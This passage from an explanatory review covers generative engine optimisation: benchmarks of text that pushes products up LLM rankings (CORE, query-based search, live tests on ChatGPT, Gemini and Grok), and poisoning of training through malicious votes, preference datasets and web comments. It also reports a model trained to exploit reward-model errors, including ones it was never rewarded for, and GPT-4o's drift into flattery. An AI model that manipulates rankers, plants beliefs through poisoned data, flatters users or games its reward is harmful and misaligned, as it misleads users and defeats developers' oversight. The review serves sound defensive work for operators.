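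| Rewrite with a summary for AI readers | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.146 | 0.079 | 0.288 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.105 | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Query-based search on Llama | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.129 |

More access did not produce a larger gain. On Llama, the query-based search moved 24% of items to first place, and the best rewrite moved 22%. The optimised strings moved at most 10%, although the researchers had fitted them to Llama.

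The likely reason is that the strings were optimised on different prompts from the one the benchmark used to score them. A string fitted to one prompt may do little under another, whereas a persuasive sentence stays persuasive. The researchers did not test strings optimised on the deployed prompt, so their results don't show that a platform whose prompt has leaked is safe from them. Results also varied across the five collections of items. One string method gained 0.18 on the largest collection but lost ground on two others. Its average gain is 0.026 if each collection counts equally, but 0.097 if each item does.

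With feedback from the ranker, the query-based search gained more than three times as much as the single attempt without feedback, even though the same language model wrote the passages for both. The search needed an average of 74 rankings per item, which a patient seller could collect from a public assistant. Unlike the other methods, it also used results from the deployed prompt, so part of its gain may come from fitting that prompt. But much of the gain carries over to other rankers. Passages developed on Llama worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral and kept roughly half of their effect on GPT-4o-mini.

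Limiting queries would probably do less to prevent this than an operator might hope, because the search's lead over the best rewrite was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, the two performed almost equally well. A seller who rewrites a description once, without querying the ranker, may get most of the available benefit.

The methods came out in much the same order on all four language models, but the gains varied widely. The rewrite that combined several styles gained more than three times as much on Mistral as on GPT-4o-mini. An operator can therefore use published results to decide which methods to test, but not to estimate how far they would move items on a different ranker. Even the order was different on the cross-encoder, where adding quotations lowered an item's rank, although it helped with every language model.

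All of these rankers are small or old by late 2026 standards, and so are the models that wrote the edits. With one persuasive passage, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.017 and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.053, but a 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict what a current frontier model could write, so an operator should run a new test with a frontier model writing the edits.

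The benchmark had no human judges, so it can't show how much of each gain was undeserved. Measuring that requires human votes, as in a paired-edit audit. An AI detector could distinguish the effective edits from unedited text on average, but ordinary filters let many of them through.

### The same text under two scripts

Nimase and colleagues also found that a method's measured gain could depend mostly on the evaluation script, the program that presents the list to the ranker and records the result. They scored one string method's texts with the script its developers had released, then scored the same texts under the benchmark's shared procedure. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and on one collection it fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

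The scripts formatted the products and worded the query differently, and only the shared procedure used ten shuffled orders. The released script also put Llama 3.1's input into a format designed for Llama 2. The researchers changed all of this at once, so they could not identify the cause. But the program that created the strings had used the same outdated format, so it is plausible that the released script tested the strings under the conditions they had been fitted to.

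The results also depend on which items are tested. The query-based search gained 0.32 on the largest collection, but no method gained more than about 0.06 on a collection of 30 products. A stress test on a few convenient products can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate how much optimised text can gain.

### Early gains and a sceptical result

The disagreement over how well rewriting works goes back to the study that introduced the term generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages in various styles. (Their set of 10,000 test queries is also called GEO-bench but has nothing to do with the newer benchmark.)

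The main measure was the share of the answer's words credited to the page, with more weight on words near the start. Adding quotations raised it from 19.3 to 27.2, on a scale where all the sources in an answer add up to 100. The gain was only about eight points, but it is a relative increase of 41%, which is the origin of the often-quoted claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics or citations also helped, while stuffing a page with keywords lowered its share. On Perplexity, adding quotations raised the same measure by about a fifth.

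GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. But the study was early in reporting that an edit's value depends on who else uses it. With citations added to all five pages, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the top page lost 30%.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, including product descriptions, news and debates. They measured how much earlier the answer cited a document after the rewrite. Only three of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all involving shop products or video games, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

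The best rewrite for shop products, which added a summary for AI readers, moved them up by an average of 0.36 places. It left 61% of them where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. Moving a product to the top of the list the model read, without changing its text, raised its ranking by 2.77 places. Ordinary search engine optimisation may therefore help a publisher more than rewriting for the language model, because the search engine usually determines what the model reads first.

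Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier study to that study's measure, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. This probably explains part of the disagreement. They also argue that the earlier study's position-weighted scores support them, but this is less convincing because those scores were only slightly lower than the plain word counts and still far above the scores for unedited pages.

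The newer benchmark makes the sceptical result harder to generalise. Nimase and colleagues also found that four of the ten rewriting styles do almost nothing. But with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and ranker, the rewrite that combined several styles raised documents by the equivalent of 0.74 places in a list of ten. That is about four times the gain Puerto and colleagues measured for shop products with the same model in both roles. When Nimase and colleagues tried this rewrite on a small sample of the sceptics' documents, with Llama as the ranker, the documents rose about 1.6 places.

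One possible explanation is that the studies used different kinds of queries. For shop products, the sceptical study used real searches, which can be quite specific, while the newer benchmark used requests such as "I am looking for a product". If a shopper asks for a wireless keyboard with a number pad, the ranker can rule out most products by their specifications. A vague request leaves more room for presentation to affect the ranking. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies' lists, documents and instructions also differed. An operator can avoid the problem by testing with a sample of real users' queries.

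The sceptical study covered only rewriting that its authors considered legitimate, so it is no evidence against query-based search.

### Promoting the last product on the list

The highest success rates come from CORE, a method that Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. It adds text to a product's description and revises that text according to how the ranker responds, using only query access. The most effective versions of the text read like a shopper's reasoning or a customer review.

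The researchers collected the ten results that Amazon returned for each of 15 product categories. They always tried to promote the last of the ten, which none of the four language models had originally placed in its top five. The better of the two styles moved this product to first place in 80.3% of trials and into the top three in 86.6%. Meaningless strings moved it to first place only about a third of the time.

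In normalised terms, this is an average gain of at least 0.80. It is not comparable with the 0.179 for the query-based search in the benchmark, because the benchmark promoted every item and shuffled the lists. In the CORE test, the language models had largely copied Amazon's order, so the last product started with a severe handicap that had little to do with its description. A decent product might have risen several places from shuffling alone. Still, the added text overcame that handicap, so a high position in the retrieved list does not protect an honest seller from a rival further down.

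Jin and colleagues also report that CORE beat earlier methods, including a query-based search that took first place about a third of the time on GPT-4o. But they developed the earlier methods' text on Llama and transferred it to the models being tested, while CORE could use feedback from those models. This gave CORE an advantage, so the comparison doesn't show that it would win if every method had the same access.

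The researchers' lab also has a commercial interest in the result. The University of Illinois project page for CORE links to TopCited.AI, a GEO platform built from the lab's work.

### A test on live engines

Some of the same researchers then tested CORE on live websites. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced LIVE-GEO, a public site with products from 80 fictional brands. The products belong to obscure categories, such as noodle dryers, so that existing brands and pages would interfere less.

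Each brand had six product pages with identical specifications. One page had the original description and seven customer reviews, and the other five each had a version rewritten with a different GEO method. Prices were within 0.2% of the brand's base price. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six links for each brand and asked them to read the pages and rank the products. They also gave the text directly to five language models without web access.

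If the wording made no difference, each page would take first place for about 17% of brands. The table shows what happened instead.

| Ranker | CORE page first | Average place of CORE page | Original page first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6, live | 76.3% | 1.74 | 2.5% |
| Grok, live | 67.5% | 2.21 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6, live | 66.3% | 2.01 | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, text only | 82.5% | 1.34 | 2.5% |
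| GPT-4o, text only | 57.5% | 2.25 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2.6, text only | 56.3% | 2.64 | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, text only | 23.8% | 2.96 | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, text only | 2.6% | 5.56 | 44.9% |

This is strong evidence that current engines can rank the same product very differently depending on how it is described, because the specifications were identical. Claude was an exception, as it ranked the CORE page last on average and usually chose either the original page or one from a method called E-GEO.

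The researchers don't explain Claude's verdicts. Claude may have learned to discount this kind of text, or it may just have different preferences. In the earlier CORE test, which used text developed with feedback from Claude itself, an older Claude model was the easiest of the four to influence. The LIVE-GEO researchers developed their text with GPT models and ChatGPT, so an optimiser who used Claude's own rankings might do much better against Claude. They also supplied the text directly, so the result doesn't show how Claude would rank the pages in a live search.

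Three features of the test probably favoured CORE or enlarged its lead. It was the only method that the researchers adjusted using live ChatGPT rankings of these products, although they excluded those rankings from the results. Three of the researchers had also helped develop CORE. Finally, the six products had the same specifications, so little except the wording distinguished them. In a real market, differences in price, features and reputation would often outweigh a small preference for one description over another.

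The engines agreed with one another less than the headline figures suggest. Any two chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands. A seller could expect CORE to help across many products, but could not be sure it would work for a particular product on a particular engine.

### What changed when the links changed order

Kong and colleagues tested two opposite orders of the six links, with equal prices. One began with the original page and ended with the CORE page, and the other was the reverse. They compared these with a random order for each brand. The figures show how often the CORE page ranked first.

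| Engine | CORE link last | CORE link first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.8% | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok | 37.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini | 23.8% | 28.8% | 82.5% |

In ChatGPT's results, an early link helps, and the random order falls between the two extremes. A tester who used only one order would have been wrong by about ten percentage points.

Gemini's results are much stranger, because the position of the CORE link is unlikely to explain the difference between the fixed and random orders. A random order puts the link at one end of the list about a third of the time. If it won only 26% of those cases, as the fixed orders suggest, then winning every case from the middle positions would give an overall rate of about 75%, but the measured rate was 82.5%. The order of the other links may also matter, or Gemini may have behaved differently on different runs.

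Repeating the random-order test on Gemini would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the researchers repeated it only on ChatGPT. The CORE page's rate there was 82.5% in one run and 83.8% in the other, and the same page won both times for 80% of brands. Until someone repeats the Gemini tests, Gemini's 66% in the main result deserves less confidence than ChatGPT's 76%.

The results also depended on how the engines reached the pages. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only a link to the brand's page and left it to find the six products, the CORE page's first-place rate fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. On Grok, it rose slightly, from 67.5% to 71.3%. The product names also included the method's name, such as "CORE" or "Original", which could have influenced the engines. With neutral names, CORE's rate on ChatGPT fell from 83.8% to 76.3%, so the names explain little of its lead.

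### Why laboratory and live gains differ

The biggest omission from most tests is retrieval. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research keeps the set of candidate documents fixed. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of an edit, but it assumes that the engine has already found the page. Even LIVE-GEO, which tested live engines on live pages, supplied the links, so it did not test whether the engines would have found those pages in an ordinary search.

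An edit can help a page at the retrieval stage and hurt it at the recommendation stage, or the reverse. Suppose an engine retrieves a page for 50% of relevant queries and recommends it in 20% of those cases, for an overall rate of 10%. A rewrite doubles the chance of a recommendation to 40% but cuts retrieval to 20%. A laboratory test with a fixed list of pages would show only the doubling, although the overall rate falls to 8%. With the benchmark's cross-encoder, added quotations would lower a page's rank, while a summary that repeats the product type would raise it. This gives some reason to worry, since search systems often use rankers of that type to choose which pages the language model will read.

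Conditions that are fixed in a laboratory test can also change in a live engine. The operator can alter the prompt or replace the model without notice, and the search engine decides the order of the pages. Text tuned on one ranker may then be judged by another with different preferences, as CORE's text was by Claude. Even without such changes, a text-only test is a poor substitute for a test on a live engine. Of the five models given the text directly, DeepSeek came closest to the live engines, but it still chose a different winner from ChatGPT for a third of the brands.

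Laboratory gains can also be too low. A real seller can spend months revising a page, publish supporting pages on other sites and copy whatever works for competitors, while a published test usually allows only one set of edits. CORE may have succeeded on ChatGPT partly because the researchers kept revising its weaker pages in response to live rankings.

Operators can measure the combined effect on retrieval and ranking better than outside researchers, because they have the real prompt and retrieval system. They can add edited pages to a private copy of the search index and run a sample of real users' queries on it. For each page, they should record how often the system retrieves it and, separately, how high the language model ranks it once retrieved. They should include some unedited pages for comparison.

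## Protecting training from manipulated feedback and web text

Outsiders can also try to change a scorer, or the language model trained with it, by supplying some of the training data. They can rate a chatbot's answers, contribute to the public preference datasets that many developers download, or publish web pages that developers collect to train language models. Developers usually run these pages through a *quality filter*, a small model that scores each page, and drop the pages with low scores. Outsiders can write pages to score well on this filter too.

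The best evidence from deployed systems concerns user ratings. The evidence on preference datasets and web text comes almost entirely from experiments.

### Ratings in deployed systems

Spam filters had this problem long before chatbots. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a learned spam filter, useless. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes real attempts against Gmail. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let such messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how much any of them changed the filter, so his account doesn't show whether they worked.

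Users' ratings have changed a deployed chatbot's behavior without any attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The model became noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably made this worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody knows how much the votes contributed.

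OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Only some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. If such checks can miss a problem caused by honest votes, they can probably also miss one caused by malicious votes on a narrower subject.

### Planting a claim with votes alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one malicious user could do with only prompts and votes. The user can't write training examples directly because the model writes every answer. The researchers got around this by asking the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. The user then upvotes false statements and downvotes true ones.

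The coin matters because users can upvote the false statement only if the model produces it. If the model always produced it, though, the upvotes would teach it little.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback. One false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. After training, the researchers dropped the coin flip and asked the model to choose between a claim of this kind and a statement that no such animal exists. The model chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. When the attacker had also added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt, this rose to 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

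The researchers used the same method to plant false financial news and a habit of writing insecure code. The table shows the results when 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious.

| Planted content | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
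| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The last column matters more in practice, since people rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two statements. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, the model gave the planted answer to only 16% of open-ended questions. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcing something the model already tends to do is easier than overriding facts it has learned. The insecure code switches off a security check on web connections, which is a common shortcut.

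The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single upvotes and downvotes. The researchers repeated the fictional-animal test with DPO, a common method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They call the effect comparable but report only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers.

In the test with false news, ordinary ratings mostly failed to cancel out a few malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of malicious ratings seemed to matter more than their share, perhaps because they all push in the same direction while ordinary ratings are about other things. But a popular chatbot may collect millions of ratings, and nobody has tested dilution on that scale.

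It is also unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial system. The researchers built the feedback records themselves, and a company might notice 200 requests to flip a coin about the same imaginary animal. Varying the wording would make the requests harder to spot, and the attack worked at least as well with varied prompts. GPT-5 gave the planted statement in 43% of coin-flip tests, so an attacker can also get answers to upvote from a much stronger model. But the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the votes, so this result does not show whether its behaviour would change.

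### Poisoned preference datasets

Someone who contributes to a public preference dataset can write the answers as well as choose the winners. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on two widely used datasets, one of which takes its preferences from Reddit votes. They added pairs in which the winning answer favourably or unfavourably mentioned a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. A language model wrote these answers to resemble the original winners, which made them hard to detect. The added pairs made up 1% of the Reddit dataset (3,500 pairs) and about 5% of the other.

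The reward models trained on this data scored the planted kind of answer above the original winner in 80% to 95% of comparisons, on average. The researchers then ran three rounds of training in which a language model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one. In 18 of 24 attacks, the share of answers with the planted opinion rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts to plant praise, the trained model praised the subject in almost every answer, whatever the question. A developer would notice that quickly, so a sensible attacker would aim for a weaker effect.

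These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were old and fairly small, and the attacker had also poisoned the examples used for the language model's initial training. A newer test suggests that the attack may be weaker under other conditions. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs used for DPO so that a model would criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with one model and 7% with another. The two studies used different training methods and planted different behaviours, so they don't directly conflict, but it isn't safe to assume that poisoning 1% of the data is generally enough.

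Biasing a reward model towards particular formatting may take less data. Zhang and colleagues first removed every example with bold text or lists from their preference data. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose an answer with a list over the same answer without one 51% of the time. Adding pairs that always favoured the list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The base dataset held at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% was no more than about 500. Even a fifth of that amount raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

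The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary datasets, because its base data contained no examples in which an answer with a list lost. In real data, such examples would counteract the bias. An outsider can still look for a feature that is rare in a public dataset and supply most of the examples that contain it. The bias can also arise by accident, if a small group of annotators likes lists.

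### Writing for a quality filter

Developers first train language models on more web text than they can read, a stage called pretraining. To select the text, many use quality filters that predict how educational a larger language model would rate a page. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information in them. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on all three filters tested.

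Even a small change in score can matter because filters use a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents failed before the rewrite and passed after it. Some of them may have deserved to pass, since a clearer page can be more educational, but the study did not ask people to compare the two versions.

Part of the problem was the ratings used to train the filters. Human raters scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model that supplies such ratings did. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers had selected documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

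Quality filters are better at catching text that looks odd than falsehoods that are well written. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers planted a secret in a model using specially constructed texts, and a standard quality filter rated all of them low quality. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that quality selection removed many openly harmful examples but let harmless-looking ones through, and sometimes discarded good data faster than bad.

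An outsider doesn't need to own a website to get text into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on somebody else's page would end up there. They worked with copies of real pages and did not post anything on live sites. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the crawled pages had comments.
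- On those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text.
- Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the rules and quality filters of a large public dataset.

The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%, roughly twice the share of documents that the same dataset takes from Wikipedia (0.067%). Adverts, by contrast, almost never get in, because the page loads them separately and the usual crawlers save only the original page. The figures come from one set of filters, and some of the sites may block automated comments, so the true rate could be quite different.

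### Whether planted text survives later training

After pretraining, developers train the model again on examples of good answers and then often on preference data. This later training may weaken whatever an outsider planted. Graf and colleagues tested this with short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models of several sizes on data in which these texts made up 0.1%, then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a sentence than to the competitor's.

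In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted texts raised this figure by 19 percentage points. After the model was trained on clean examples of chat answers, the increase fell to 2.6 points, which could be chance. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The smaller remaining effect in the larger model is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than either, but the trend may not continue to that scale.

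Other studies disagree on how well planted behaviour survives later training. Most of them plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two earlier studies as evidence that the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. One of them, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. But in its own tests, later safety training cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and to nearly zero in a smaller open model.

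Preference training has given mixed results against behaviour planted in the previous training stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference data deactivated a backdoor. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on maths problems weakened the planted behaviour, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model became worse at its ordinary tasks.

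Later training therefore reduces the effect of planted text in most of these tests, but an operator can't assume that it removes the effect entirely. It probably works best when it covers the same kind of question as the planted text. Training on general chat, for example, may not change how a model rates a particular brand of dishwasher.

### Documents about a reward model's errors

A language model can also learn from web text what reward models score highly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned this from made-up documents. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They had a language model write articles, company memos and other documents that presented these errors as real, and trained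 Claude 3.5 Haiku on them.

The documents alone had little effect on how often the model exploited the supposed errors. The researchers then trained it with a reward that really did contain 47 of the errors but not the other five. The model learned to exploit the 47, as expected, but it also began to exploit the five, for which it had never been rewarded. It had apparently learned to do whatever, according to the documents, reward models score highly. Models not trained on the documents exploited the five much less, and the researchers found the same pattern when they held out different sets of five errors.

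Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got a similar result when they used the same documents to train the Llama 3.3 70B model mentioned earlier, which has a concealed objective. The model exploited the held-out errors after DPO, but not after ordinary training on high-scoring answers. Whether a model acts on this knowledge may therefore depend on how the developer trains it afterwards.

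The errors were fictional, which suggests that a false claim about what reward models favour could change the behaviour of a language model that has learned to seek high rewards. A chocolate company, for example, would have a reason to publish such a claim. This is speculative, because the researchers trained the model on many documents about the errors and deliberately rewarded it for exploiting them, and an outsider controls neither step. But a developer with a flawed reward model may reward exploitation unintentionally, and the web already contains plenty of accurate writing about the real flaws of reward models.

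The study also tested whether auditors could find the cause. The researchers mixed the documents into a sample of ordinary pretraining data, at a rate of one in 10,000, and asked four teams to investigate the model. All three teams with access to the data found the documents, one after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. The task may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because the documents stated the errors outright. Even so, operators should keep their training data in a form they can search.

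### What operators can do, and what it costs

**Weighting raters.** An operator can give more weight to raters who tend to agree with trusted reviewers. This reduces the influence of careless and malicious accounts, but also of honest people with unusual expertise or tastes. A patient attacker can vote honestly for a while to earn a high weight. Weighting also wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem if most users sincerely preferred the flattering answers.

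Developers can similarly weight web text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, trusting pages less if anyone can post on them anonymously, and comparing two copies of the same page for changes. All of these would also remove some useful material, since the best answer to a technical question is often in a comment.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute, or reducing the weight of each further report. If an account's first rating counts fully, its second as half, its third as a third, and so on, then 200 ratings from one account count as only about six. But 200 accounts with one rating each still count as 200, and Bursztein warns that such limits have contributed to a busy black market in accounts. These limits therefore make an attack more expensive but don't prevent it. They also discard information from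 the most active honest users.

With a cap of five ratings per account, the attacker in the MIT experiment would have needed 40 accounts instead of one. That might deter a prankster but probably not a company promoting a product, so a cap works best with checks for accounts that vote alike.

**Holding out trusted comparisons.** The operator can pay reliable people to judge a set of comparisons, keep these out of training, and refuse to release any new scorer that does badly on them. This costs money, and the set needs regular additions as products and tactics change. It also catches only the problems it covers. In the *Best-of-Venom* experiment, the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% after poisoning, so a general test would have missed the problem. Comparisons between the planted kind of answer and the original winner would have exposed it easily, because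 the planted answer's share of wins rose from 22% to 88% on the smaller dataset.

An operator can't test every brand and political subject, but can test those that someone has an obvious motive to manipulate, along with any features that the scorer over-rewarded in a paired-edit audit.

Developers can also train the reward model on trusted comparisons and the language model on cheaper public examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a reward model trained on clean data rarely picked the planted answers early in training, but did pick them once most of the available answers contained the planted opinion. This approach therefore only helps if the language model's own data is reasonably clean. It is also expensive, since developers use public preference data largely to avoid paying for their own.

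**Training with and without a suspect source.** If the operator suspects a particular dataset or group of accounts, the most direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with that data and one without, and compare their preferences. Zhang and colleagues used essentially this method to measure the effect of a few hundred biased pairs. The operator should train each version more than once, because results vary between runs, and should replace the suspect data with the same amount of ordinary data to keep the training sets the same size.

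The extra runs are usually practical for a reward model, but pretraining a large language model is too expensive to repeat, and a small model is an imperfect substitute. In the experiment with planted comments, the smallest model kept much more of the bias after later training than the largest did, so a test on small models could raise a false alarm. Comparing a new model with the previous version on the same requests takes much less computation, and Bursztein recommends it for spam filters. But the result reflects every change between the two versions, so the operator may learn that something went wrong without learning which source to remove.

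## Detecting text written to raise a score

An operator who can't stop outsiders from optimising their pages may try to detect the optimised text and discount it. To do this, the operator must decide what counts as an offence. Search companies and researchers define it differently, so a published detection rate means little unless readers know which definition it is based on.

### What deserves a flag

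One view is that optimisation is ordinary editing. Google (2026) published a guide on 15 May for website owners who want to appear in its AI answers, with advice such as offering unique content. Google calls this work "still SEO" in the guide, according to Search Engine Journal. A publisher who follows the guide is optimising with Google's approval.

Optimisation may also help small brands. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, compared AI search tools with Google's ordinary results and found that the AI tools strongly favoured third-party coverage over brands' own pages and were biased towards big brands. A small firm can't easily get more press coverage, but it can edit its own page. In the study that introduced GEO, the lowest-ranked page gained most when every page added citations. That gain is fair only if the page deserved a higher rank, and the same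 edits also work for someone selling a bad product.

The opposing view is that optimised pages displace better ones. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, argue that optimisation can give a page more visibility than its authority or relevance justifies, and that generative engines make this worse because readers see one answer and have to do extra work to inspect its sources. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how often it happens. Measuring this would require people to compare the pages that rose with the pages they replaced.

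Google forbids some optimisation too. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the company clarified on the day it published the guide that its spam policies apply to AI answers. Software can check for some banned practices, such as white text on a white background, but it has to exempt the collapsible sections and screen-reader text that the policies allow. Other bans depend on a page's purpose, such as the ban on mass-produced pages meant mainly to manipulate rankings.

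It is hard to tell from a finished page why it was written. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, note that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. Researchers therefore label texts by how they were edited, and they disagree about which edits count. Li and colleagues counted any page rewritten by an optimisation method as an attack. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, divided nine rewriting styles into two groups before testing. They wanted their detector to flag the five that invent or inflate material, such as by adding quotations, and pass the four that only change the style, such as by using plainer language. Chu and colleagues tried to detect any optimisation, but warn that a flagged page may be neither false nor harmful.

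An operator most needs to know whether an edit raised the score by more than it helped readers, but none of these labels shows this. Measuring it requires human votes, as in a paired-edit audit, and none of the three teams collected them.

Detecting optimisation also doesn't establish whether a page is true. The BBC journalist's hot-dog article was false, but a plainly written version would have been just as false and harder to flag. A page can also score higher by using true statistics and a confident tone, and a fact-checker would find no errors in it. Some rewriting methods do invent quotations and figures, which a check against outside records could catch. Li and colleagues regard fact-checking as ineffective because rewritten pages stay faithful to the originals, but that isn't true of these methods.

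Whether a person or a chatbot wrote a page is a separate question from whether it was written to raise a score. A person can optimise a page by hand, and an honest publisher can have a chatbot write one without trying to influence rankings.

### Keyword lists and perplexity filters

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious words. Nimase and colleagues, whose benchmark compared 15 ways of pushing an item up a ranking, tested a list of 24 words and 54 phrases, including "best" and "top choice". The list flagged about 6% of the unedited descriptions and 74% of the rewrites that combined several styles, but only 19% of the rewrites that added statistics, because statistics can be added without promotional words.

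Honest writers use these words too. The list flagged none of the unedited descriptions in two of the benchmark's five collections, but 20% of those in the collection that included news, debates and web pages. Yu and colleagues also used two lists of patterns typical of CORE, the method that adds a shopper's reasoning or a customer review to a listing. These lists wrongly flagged 14% and 20% of honest texts, partly because words such as "first" and "then" appear in ordinary product descriptions.

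A perplexity filter looks for unnatural text. A language model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Then:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Higher values mean the text was less predictable to the model. Security researchers developed perplexity filters to catch the garbled strings that a computer search produces, and they still do that fairly well. In the benchmark, adding an optimised string multiplied a description's perplexity by 1.6 to 9, depending on the method.

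The fluent rewrites that raised an item's rank most had lower perplexity than the originals, as one would expect of text from a language model. A filter for surprising text therefore misses them. Filtering out unusually predictable text instead would also catch legitimate pages that someone had polished with AI.

Li and colleagues tried a filter that removed pages with unusually high or low perplexity. It flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 ordinary ones (4.5%), so a flagged page was less likely to be a rewrite than a page chosen at random. Five language models used the rewritten page in 50.3% of their answers without the filter and 50.0% with it.

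### AI judges

An AI judge can consider a text's purpose. Nimase and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They used the probability it gave to "Yes" as a score and set the threshold so that the judge flagged 6% of unedited descriptions, the same share as the keyword list.

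| Edit | Flagged by keyword list | Flagged by AI judge | Perplexity compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best string optimised on Llama's weights | 54% | 100% | 4.3 times |
| Query-based search, Llama writing | 44% | 60% | 0.8 times |
| Query-based search, Qwen writing | 43% | 22% | 0.8 times |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 74% | 31% | 0.4 times |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 40% | 76% | 0.7 times |
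| Rewrite with added statistics | 19% | 74% | 0.8 times |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 31% | 10% | 0.9 times |
| Rewrite with a summary for AI readers | 39% | 18% | 0.4 times |

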